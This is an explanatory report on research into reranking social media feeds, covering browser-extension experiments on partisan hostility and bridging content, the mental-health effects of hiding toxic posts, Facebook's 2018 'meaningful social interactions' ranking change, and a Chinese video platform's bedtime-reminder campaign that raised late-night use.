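When someone opens a feed in a web browser, the page requests a batch of posts from the platform's server. The researchers' browser extension intercepts the batch before it reaches the screen and sends the text to a server that the researchers run. Software there, often a language model, scores each post for a trait such as hostility toward a political party. The server then sorts the posts by score, removes some or adds others, and returns the new batch to the page, where it looks like an ordinary feed to the user.

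Suppose X delivers 50 posts and the researchers want to demote hostile ones. If the second, fifth and ninth posts are hostile, the extension moves them to the end, and the third post moves up to second. Users who scroll far enough still see all 50.

Scoring delays the feed by a second or more. If only the treated users had to wait, they might use the platform less for that reason alone, so researchers give the control group the same delay. They survey everyone before and after the experiment, and sometimes insert short questions that look much like posts into the feed. The inserted questions measure how people feel while scrolling, and the later surveys show whether the feeling lasts.

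*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, warns that incomplete access to a platform's posts and models limits the validity of any outside study. Researchers who want to show people more of a certain kind of post often have to find those posts elsewhere, because a browser extension that reorders the feed receives only a small part of what the platform could have shown.

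### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used the method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Science* published the final version in 2025. The 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who completed the study used X for ten days, and the researchers left their feeds unchanged for the first three.

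The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains how the software chose which posts to move. It first picked out political posts. A language model then checked each one for eight attitudes:

- hostility toward the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
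- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from opponents
- a biased reading of politicized facts

Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about 11 percent of what participants saw before the intervention.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half of the participants, which cut their exposure by 91 percent compared with the control group. In the other, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds that agreed with the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

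The table shows the effects on 100-point scales, compared with each experiment's own control group. All of them are statistically significant.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

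The researchers estimate that two degrees is about how much Americans' feelings toward the other party have cooled in three years. The changes in anger and sadness were brief. When participants looked back on their week after the study, the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they reported. Neither experiment affected how calm or excited people felt at any point.

The two interventions had effects of similar size, even though one changed exposure about four times as much as the other. Perhaps a prominent added post matters more than a missing one the user never knew about, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle this. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the gain in warmth and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for the loss.

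Engagement did not change significantly in either experiment, according to the preprint. Participants shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group, and liked 4.15 percent, compared with 4.96 percent. A company would care about declines of that size if they were real, but the study was too small to distinguish them from chance. The researchers write that a larger study might find differences.

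Hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, but political posts as a group drew more than other posts. A feed ranked by engagement may therefore spread hostile posts simply because it ranks political posts higher.

Most participants (74 percent) said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so they are unlikely to have tailored their answers to please the researchers. But the sample was limited to people with a party affiliation and at least 5 percent political content in their feeds, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in feeling lasted. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that results from one platform may not apply to another,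 or to the same platform four years later.

### Five rankers on three platforms

A much larger experiment followed within weeks. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms, or rankers, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They chose two and found the other three through a competition judged by a panel of academics. Most rankers promote bridging content (posts that people on opposing sides value) or posts that show traits such as curiosity and compassion.

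*Uprank Bridging* only changes the order of posts and comments. It uses classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that score a text for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The ranker averages the six scores and puts the texts with the highest averages first.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts with the same average and subtracts points for two groups of bad traits:

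score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity includes insults and threats. In a hypothetical example, a nurse writes movingly about losing a patient, then blames the other party's voters. The post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.7 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity. Another post asks how families of all kinds pay for childcare and scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The first ranker places the nurse's post higher, with 0.6 against 0.5. The second places the childcare post higher, with 0.45 against 0.05. On average, both rankers moved posts by about 30 percent of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

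*Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of a user's posts with posts that contradict common ideas about Democrats and Republicans. The instructions for its language model include examples, such as Texas producing more solar energy than California. The ranker also looks for posts in which a source the user tends to agree with takes a position the user doesn't share.

*Diverse Approval* replaces all posts about political or social issues. A language model estimates how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. To qualify, a post needs at least a 3 from both, and its score is the lower of the two ratings. The team did not systematically check these estimates against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans.

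*Add News* inserts stories from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings into the user's feed without removing anything. The stories match the subjects already in the feed and make up to 15 percent of it. A quarter come from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from centrist ones.

The final sample was 9,386 people, with about 2,700 in the control group and between 1,300 and 1,450 in each ranker's group. (The published group sizes add up to 9,709 because they include some people who did not complete the first survey.) The study ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had had their new feeds for only roughly three to four months when the last survey took place in mid-January. The two bridging rankers started on September 6, and the other three started in early October (October 21 on Facebook). Stray and colleagues cite industry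 experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so the survey probably came late enough to capture more than the effect of novelty.

### A small fall in polarization

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization with an index that combined how warmly people felt toward each party and how comfortable they were having friends in it. In an analysis planned in advance, the five rankers combined lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the two parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

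The table compares the rankers. Polarization and reported experiences are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experiences | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
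| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

All five estimates for polarization have the same sign. This is encouraging, but the estimates are not independent, because all the rankers share one control group. The differences between rankers are too small to establish which is best.

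The evidence for the overall effect is moderate. After a strict correction for chance findings among the study's ten main outcomes, the polarization result would no longer be statistically significant, but the worsening of reported experiences would be. Taken alone, the 1.5-degree change is also just short of significance by the usual standard, with an interval from a fall of 3 degrees to a rise of 0.1. Among people who had not used X before the rankers started, the effect on the index was about half as large and not significant, so it is uncertain whether the rankers reduce polarization on Facebook and Reddit.

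Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found and suggest that results in this line of research may be replicable, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's team asked only about feelings toward the other party. In Stray's larger study, part of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party and part from feeling warmer toward the other, and neither part was statistically significant by itself. Both experiments did move feelings in the intended direction, which earlier changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds had not done. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account for general readers, attributes the difference mainly to the algorithms, since none of Meta's experiments had selected posts for bridging qualities.

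### More time on X, worse experiences

Across the five rankers, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook, 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, and 0.32 minutes more on X. In the browsers that the extension could observe, participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, so they spent roughly 7 percent less time on Facebook and 11 percent more on X.

The combined figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of the five rankers would give a gain on X of only 0.13 minutes, because *Diverse Approval* reduced time there by half a minute. The combined gain on X may therefore come mostly from the two bridging rankers.

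Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms have not always found the best available balance between the good of the business and the good of society. The result for X supports this for at least some of the rankers, though the researchers do not know why the platforms differed. The extension could not record time on phones, so some of the extra minutes on X may be time that people would otherwise have spent in the phone app.

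The rankers also slightly worsened an index of people's reported experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The index combines questions about whether people had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Both added posts from strangers to the feed, and *Challenging Stereotypes* also removed posts that users may have valued. News can be depressing even when it is accurate and balanced.

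*Add News* was estimated to reduce polarization the most, but it also worsened users' experiences the most. A company that ranked by long-term user value, as the Better Feeds model bill would require, might have to reject it. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization by nearly as much without a significant decline in users' experiences.

The study found no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The wellbeing estimate rules out a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. More surprisingly, the study found no improvement in how well informed participants were, even among those with *Add News*. To measure this, each survey asked participants to tell real headlines from altered ones, but five headlines per survey may be too few to detect what someone learns from extra news in a feed. General trust in other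 people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

### Hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

Wellbeing was a secondary concern in these two experiments, but mental health was the main outcome in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026). Their extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. It used a Jigsaw classifier that predicts what share of people would call a text toxic, and hid anything that scored above one third.

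The filter removed nearly all toxic items, which made up 0.05 percent of what the treated group saw, compared with 7.75 percent for the control group. But symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on standard questionnaires, which was 31 percent before the experiment, rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control group.

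Removing posts of any kind might bother people, so the researchers also had the extension hide a similar number of random posts from another group's feeds. This group did no worse than people whose feeds were left alone, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular. The researchers ran the experiment during the 2024 campaign and again in mid-2025, with similar results.

They think the filter cut people off from others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, although only the second round measured it because the question wasn't added in time for the first. The effect on symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions center on topics instead of personal ties. Much of the hidden political content also came from the user's own side. Depending on the platform, 37 to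 48 percent of toxic political posts favored the user's party and 9 to 15 percent favored the other. Someone worried about abortion law, for example, might have stopped seeing posts from angry friends who shared that worry, and so felt more alone with it.

The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, because the others did not complete the second survey or had no recorded activity. The two groups lost people at similar rates, so dropout probably did not cause the effect, but a result this unexpected needs a larger replication. The explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to have more friends in their feed.

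The finding appears to conflict with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* left wellbeing unchanged, with an estimate that rules out a change of more than about 0.06 standard deviations. But participants in one study answered questions about good moods and energy, while those in the other answered questions about symptoms. The ranker also only moved toxic posts down, where a user could still come across a friend's angry comment, whereas the filter removed them. Demotion may be safer than removal, and an experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one or the other. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also suggest labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions.

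The result is a problem for regulators who use exposure as a proxy for outcomes. A platform trying to protect mental health, one of the risks named in the EU's Digital Services Act, could show an inspector that it had removed more than 99 percent of toxic posts, but this evidence suggests its users could still be worse off.

### Would the effects be larger on a whole platform?

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankers would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them than they did in the experiment, for three reasons. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarized also share less polarizing material, which affects others. Politicians, journalists and other creators would also have a reason to produce more bridging content if it reached more people.

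The argument about phones is the simplest. Participants had to do at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer. If a typical participant did 40 percent there, and if effects grow in proportion to exposure, reordering every feed would increase the effect from 1.5 degrees to about 3.7. But the harm would grow in the same proportion, with the decline in reported experiences going from 0.038 to about 0.095 standard deviations. Effects may not be proportional to exposure anyway, as the two experiments on hostile posts suggest.

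The other two reasons depend on how people respond to one another, which an extension on a few thousand computers cannot test. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials suit outcomes that each person experiences separately but are poorly suited to society-wide ones such as polarization. If so, a small effect in a trial may understate the effect of a platform-wide change, but the additional effects might not be good. Creators might learn to satisfy the classifiers without becoming more constructive. For example, a campaign could open every attack with a personal story and a polite question, since both raise the bridging score. Creators had no reason to do this during the experiment because so few people used the ranker.

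The sample also limits what the results can show. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 and screened about 255,000 people to obtain it. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only a little over half kept it for a week. These early departures can't have biased the comparison, because every participant saw the platform's ordinary ranking for at least the first two weeks. Later departures could have, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The results therefore describe Americans who use social media on a computer and tolerate research software on it for months, and 62 percent of them were Democrats or leaned that way.

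Jigsaw helped pay for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, including the two rankers built on its classifiers, and some of the co-authors work there. Jigsaw's parent, Google, owns none of the three platforms but has an interest in showing that the classifiers are useful. The published results don't suggest that the funding skewed the findings in Jigsaw's favor. *Uprank Bridging*, the purest test of Jigsaw's bridging scores, had no significant effect on polarization. Jigsaw also helped fund the Warwick experiment, which found that filtering with its best-known classifier made people feel worse.

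### Who decides that less polarization is good?

Participants in these experiments agreed to small changes in their feeds, but they did not choose the goal of liking the other party more. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the only purposes stated in the invitation were research on the effects of social media and making a "better user experience". If a platform adopted one of the rankers as its default, it would steer the political feelings of millions of people who had not asked for this.

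Stray and colleagues recognize the problem and answer that their purpose is to "transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms", not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. They regard disagreement as a normal part of democracy, but harmful when it turns into loyalty to one's own group and hostility toward the other. To put this into practice, they used measures that other researchers had established, such as the feeling thermometer, empathy for the other side and support for political violence.

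This describes a reasonable goal but does not show who has the authority to set it. The thermometer can't distinguish destructive from constructive conflict. If a party tried to overturn an election, many citizens would feel colder toward it, and some would say they should. A ranker that warmed their feelings would still count as a success by this measure. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization leads people to support violence or undemocratic behavior. Their study found a small fall in polarization and no change in support for violence.

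Piccardi and colleagues defend their choice of target differently. They took the eight attitudes from earlier research that treats them as threats to democracy whichever party they come from, and they found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans. They also demoted posts rather than removing them because of possible "censorship concerns", co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University. Participants could still find the hostile posts by scrolling, but their exposure fell by 91 percent, so for someone whose post is demoted, the difference from removal may be smaller than it seems.

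A defender of the rankers can reply that no feed is neutral, since engagement ranking also affects political feelings and users did not choose its goal either. This is a good argument against treating the present feed as the natural one, but it does not establish that researchers or companies should choose the replacement.

Letting users choose their feed would avoid much of the difficulty. Piccardi's team has released its code so that others can build ranking systems, according to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature*. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building open-source software to offer such feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply ranking algorithms. But the people who choose such a feed, like those who use an off switch, may be the ones who need it least.

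## Wellbeing changes made by platforms themselves

A company can change what its recommender learns and what creators post, sometimes by accident, while researchers with a browser extension cannot. Facebook's 2018 ranking change affected what publishers and political parties posted. A Chinese video platform's 2022 campaign encouraging users to go to bed seems to have affected what its recommender learned about them.

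### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that contact with other people is better for wellbeing than passively watching videos or reading articles.

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of Facebook's News Feed, explained that the ranking would favor posts from friends and family. The software would also predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and place those higher. Facebook would continue to demote posts that goaded people into commenting.

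Facebook also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites leaked documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. People were also writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The two motives are compatible when a friend's holiday photo starts a conversation, but they conflict when a post draws comments because it makes people angry.

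Facebook measured success with a point system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

It then adjusted the total for how close the people involved were. Emoji reactions had already counted five times as much as likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to that headline because the same weight applied to "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad". The objection is fair, because the formula rewarded strong responses in general, though angry posts were one reliable way to get them.

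One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people supposedly say, received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters criticized BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned 480,000 points before any adjustment, the same as 480,000 likes. The points did not depend on whether the conversation was friendly or hostile.

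BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and cited it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

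### Less time, more interaction

Facebook announced at the end of January 2018 that people were spending 50 million fewer hours a day on the service. This was a drop of roughly 5 percent, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. In Fox Business' transcript, *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2018), Zuckerberg attributed the drop to changes in video recommendations and other quality changes in late 2017. Public Radio Tulsa's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) also notes that the figure predates the News Feed change, so it does not measure the effect of the new ranking.

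Zuckerberg expected the new ranking to further reduce time spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that it did, but give no figure. Tests in August 2018 also showed that the ranking had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Zuckerberg had told investors that time spent interacting was worth more to the business than passive watching, because people who care about a post are more willing to see ads. A fall in time spent is therefore poor evidence that a company has put wellbeing ahead of profit.

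### What the leaked research found

Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had become worse. These surveys are hard to interpret, because users may have grown unhappy with Facebook for other reasons. In the company's holdout that year, described earlier, slightly more people were highly satisfied with the new ranking than with the old one.

But the holdout could not detect one of the most serious possible effects, that political parties would post more attacks in response to the ranking change. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. If parties post more attacks, users with the old ranking see them too, so everyone could see angrier posts while the difference between the groups stayed at zero.

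The evidence that this happened comes mostly from the parties. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own tone, and nobody compared them with parties unaffected by the change. Still, the complaints came from several countries and fit the incentives in the point system.

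Facebook's tests of possible remedies provide better evidence. Its data scientists had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

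Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the MSI measure two years earlier in the name of wellbeing.

Facebook gradually cut the weight of the angry emoji in its ranking formula and finally set it to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, reports that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or toxic content about politics and health.

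Facebook disputed the overall picture. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and argued that a company can reject a researcher's proposal because of its drawbacks without ignoring the research. Another spokesperson, Lena Pietsch, defended the ranking change in a statement published by CBS News (*Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*). She said that polarization in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased.

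This is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole. But the memos claimed only that one ranking change had rewarded angrier posts, which national trends over several decades can neither confirm nor refute. Clegg is right that remedies have drawbacks, but according to Stepanov, the one that worried Zuckerberg was a loss of engagement.

### An experiment with bedtime reminders

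Facebook changed its ranking for almost everyone, so outsiders have to reconstruct the effects from memos. There is better evidence about a much smaller change on a Chinese platform, because the company made it for a random group of users and shared the records with researchers. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) does not name the platform, which has more than 400 million daily users. The average user receives about 400 videos and spends 1.8 hours on the app each day.

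The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022, two months after China's ban on addictive models took effect. The platform asked 28 celebrities, including actors, singers, comedians and a pianist, to record short videos. Each told viewers, as if speaking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep.

The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its registered users to the campaign and the rest to a control group. When someone in the campaign group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software changed the score of the reminder videos:

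score = usual score + boost

A boosted reminder still had to outrank other videos to appear, and the boost ended once a user had received one. Over eight days, the platform therefore deliberately promoted at most one video out of roughly 3,200 for each person. In the campaign group, 18.5 percent of users received a reminder, while 2.3 percent of the control group received one through ordinary recommendations.

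Luo and colleagues analyzed a random sample of 100,000 people from each group, all of whom had used the app on the first day. The two groups had used the app equally in the week before and were nearly identical in gender, type of community, city tier and phone price, with no category differing by more than 0.35 percentage points. The researchers measured total time on the app, time between 1 and 5 a.m., time playing videos and time watching live streams. They recorded how much of each person's feed came from each of 38 content categories.

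The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. While it ran, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. The table shows the difference over the next eight weeks. Its figures for the campaign differ slightly from the ones above because they come from weekly records instead of daily ones.

| | Campaign | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
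|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +6.0% | +4.8% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +1.0% | +0.9% | Not significant |
| Playing videos | +2.5% | +1.2% | +1.2% | +1.1% | Not significant |
| Live streams | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

These averages cover the whole campaign group, the large majority of whom never received a reminder. Only about 16 in every 100 people received one because of the boost, so if the reminders caused the whole difference, the effect on those people must have been about six times the average. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use among those people rose by 93 percent and total use by 13.5 percent.

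The late-night result is statistically strong. In the weekly data, the 95 percent confidence interval for the campaign period is about 12 to 16 percent, and the effect stays clearly significant through week 8. The lasting effect on total use is much less certain, because it is not significant at the 5 percent level in several of the weeks after the campaign and disappears after week 6.

Two checks suggest that the boost worked as designed. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Among these people, the campaign group neither received more reminders nor used the app more than the control group. The campaign also showed no effect on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select.

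The campaign itself could have influenced who stayed up, which weakens the first check. The researchers therefore repeated the check with people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Their total use did not change either, and their late-night use was slightly lower in the campaign group, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The reminders may have persuaded a few people who didn't normally stay up.

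### How a reminder could change the feed

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing many users too few celebrity videos to learn who liked them. They call the campaign "forced exploration", since it made the software try something it would normally have passed over. The proposed process has four steps:

1. The recommender underestimates someone's interest in celebrities and rarely shows them. The person has few chances to watch such videos, so the data give the software little reason to revise its estimate.
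2. The boost puts a famous actor in the feed at 2 a.m., and the person watches instead of swiping away.
3. The platform retrains its models on the new data. The recommender now shows the person more celebrity videos, along with other videos that celebrity fans tend to like.
4. The boost ends, but the revised estimate remains. The feed suits the person better than before, so the person keeps watching more.

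A mathematical model explains why ordinary use might never correct the first mistake. It assumes that changing recommendations has a cost, such as retraining or engineering work, so the platform acts only when the new data would move its estimate far enough:

change the feed if: weight of new data × gap between true and estimated interest > threshold

The weight lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the new data are more informative relative to the information the system already has. Below the threshold, in what Luo and colleagues call the "inaction zone", the system does not change the feed.

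Suppose the best feed for someone would contain 30 percent celebrity videos, the system's estimate is 10 percent, and the threshold is 5 percentage points. Ordinary use produces few reactions to celebrity videos, so the new data get a weight of only 0.1 and would move the estimate by 0.1 × 20, or 2 points. This is below the threshold, so the feed doesn't change. The campaign produces more informative data with a weight of 0.5, which would move the estimate by 10 points. This exceeds the threshold, so the feed goes to 20 percent celebrity videos and stays there after the campaign.

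Luo and colleagues present the threshold as a simplification and cannot observe it. Their experiment doesn't test whether a threshold exists, because a recommender that adjusted itself after every video would also learn more about someone who had been shown a celebrity than about someone who hadn't.

The changes in people's feeds partly support the explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9 percent larger share of the campaign group's recommendations than of the control group's, anime a 2.5 percent larger share and sports 1.3 percent. The share was 2.4 percent smaller for books, 1.8 percent smaller for cars and 1.3 percent smaller for current affairs. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had been seeing before the experiment.

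Celebrity entertainment, however, grew by only 0.6 percent, from a base of about 2 percent of the feed. For someone who sees 400 videos a day, that is one extra celebrity video every three weeks on average across the campaign group, or about two a week among those who received a reminder because of the boost. If the system had detected a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity videos would probably have gained more than games.

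The time of day could explain some of the pattern. The recommender uses the hour as an input, and people may well watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at noon. The researchers calculated each category's share over whole days, so anyone who stayed up later could have received a different mix even if the recommender had learned nothing new about that person. Comparing what the two groups received at the same hour would show how much this matters.

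### Novelty, advertising and other explanations

Novelty does not easily explain the rise in late-night use. People might have stayed to look for more videos like the film star's unusual bedtime message, but that effect should fade once the videos stop appearing, and the rise lasted at least eight weeks. Habit is harder to rule out, because someone who stays up until 3 a.m. for a week may continue to do so. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, not change the mix of content across dozens of categories. Their reply is less convincing if the new habit is watching at a different hour.

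The reminders may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, the researchers separated what the platform recommended from how people responded:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people played

People played a larger share of the videos they were shown in nearly every category. These increases were not clearly larger in categories closer to celebrity content, although they should have been if the reminders had advertised celebrities. Recommendations, however, increased more in those categories. Luo and colleagues conclude that the software had become better at choosing videos for each person.

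The test is evidence against the advertising explanation but does not rule it out. An advertisement that increased people's appetite for celebrity videos would also generate data that led the recommender to supply more of them. The extra supply could then hide the increased appetite, because even a keen fan plays a smaller share of the videos when there are more of them. The researchers also concede that the reminders might have made people fonder of the platform in general, although live streams should probably have gained too in that case.

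If the learning explanation is right, the changes should be largest among people whose interest in celebrities the system had detected but not yet measured well. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. The share of celebrity videos rose most in the second and third groups, by 1.1 and 1.7 percent, and hardly at all in the group that had received the most. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant and were measured only during the campaign, so they add little evidence for the explanation.

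Data from the campaign group could also have changed the control group's feeds, because some parts of the recommender learn from all users together. If this raised late-night use by 1 percent in the control group, while use rose by 15 percent in the campaign group, the experiment would show a difference of only 14 percentage points. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds. They expect this effect to be small, because only a tenth of users were in the campaign and recommendations depend mostly on each user's own history.

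The platform could test the learning explanation much more directly by sending reminders to two random groups and keeping one group's campaign-period data out of later training. If late-night use remained high only in the group whose data the models had used, retraining would be the likely cause. If it remained equally high in both, habit or a lasting change in taste would be more likely. A third group could receive the same message from an unknown doctor, which would show whether the celebrities mattered.

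### Limits of a single platform

Other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment because they do not know which platform ran it, and the company did not even tell Luo and colleagues how large the boost was. The campaign also coincided with China's May Day holiday, when many people can sleep late, so the same reminders might have a smaller effect in an ordinary week. An app where people follow friends, or one that already recommends many celebrities, might show no such effect.

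The experiment also did not measure sleep. Some people may have moved their late-night viewing from another app and slept as much as before. Research by Uttara Ananthakrishnan, described by the Foster School of Business, links adopting TikTok to less sleep but finds no such link for heavy Netflix use. This makes lost sleep plausible, but the research studied a different app and a different question. The experimenters also did not ask people whether they were glad to have found more videos they liked or wished they had gone to bed.

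### A required message is also training data

Chinese regulators want platforms to prevent addiction, and the European Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks at night. A platform could respond to either demand with a campaign like this one. The campaign would look successful if the platform reported only how many people received a bedtime reminder, because the boost multiplied that number by eight.

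Measuring late-night use only during the campaign would have revealed the failure but missed most of the increase. If the control group's late-night use was about the same every week, roughly three quarters of the extra use came after the campaign ended. Other reminders could reduce use during the campaign but increase it overall. Suppose a one-week campaign lowers use by 3 percent while it runs, but the recommender learns from it and use is then 1 percent higher for eight weeks. The net increase is 5 percent of a week's use, but a report written on the campaign's last day would show a decrease.

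A regulator that requires such a message could therefore also require the platform to keep a random control group for two or three months afterward and publish what both groups watched and when. The dates on which the platform retrained its models would also be useful, because a jump in use just after retraining would support the learning explanation, while a gradual change that began earlier would count against it.

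Keeping the reminders out of the training data, which sounds simpler, would solve only part of the problem. If a person stays for another half hour after a reminder, the models will still learn from their reactions to dozens of ordinary videos. Showing the message on a separate screen would at least avoid promoting any particular kind of video. Luo and colleagues leave open whether changes to the interface have similar side effects.

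They also suggest that platforms could use short campaigns to discover tastes their recommenders have missed, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of a wellbeing campaign. A company that had to send bedtime messages could test several versions and keep the one after which people watched the most.

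## How to test whether a ranking objective has changed

A feed can change while the ranking objective stays the same, because the platform has retrained its models or people are posting about different things. The objective can also change with little effect on the feed, as Li and Gao's simulation of X suggested. To find out whether the objective has changed, an inspector can examine the system directly or compare the feeds it produces.

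### What X has published

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking system, but the contents have varied between releases. In the table, the "trained model" is the neural network that makes the predictions, including everything it learned from data.

| Release | Main contents | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code and ranking weights | Trained model, training data, advertising code |
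| January 2026 | Code for a new ranking system | Ranking weights, trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | A small trained model that outsiders can run | The full-size model |
| August 2026 | Ranking weights, filters, core ranker | Proof that X's servers run this code |

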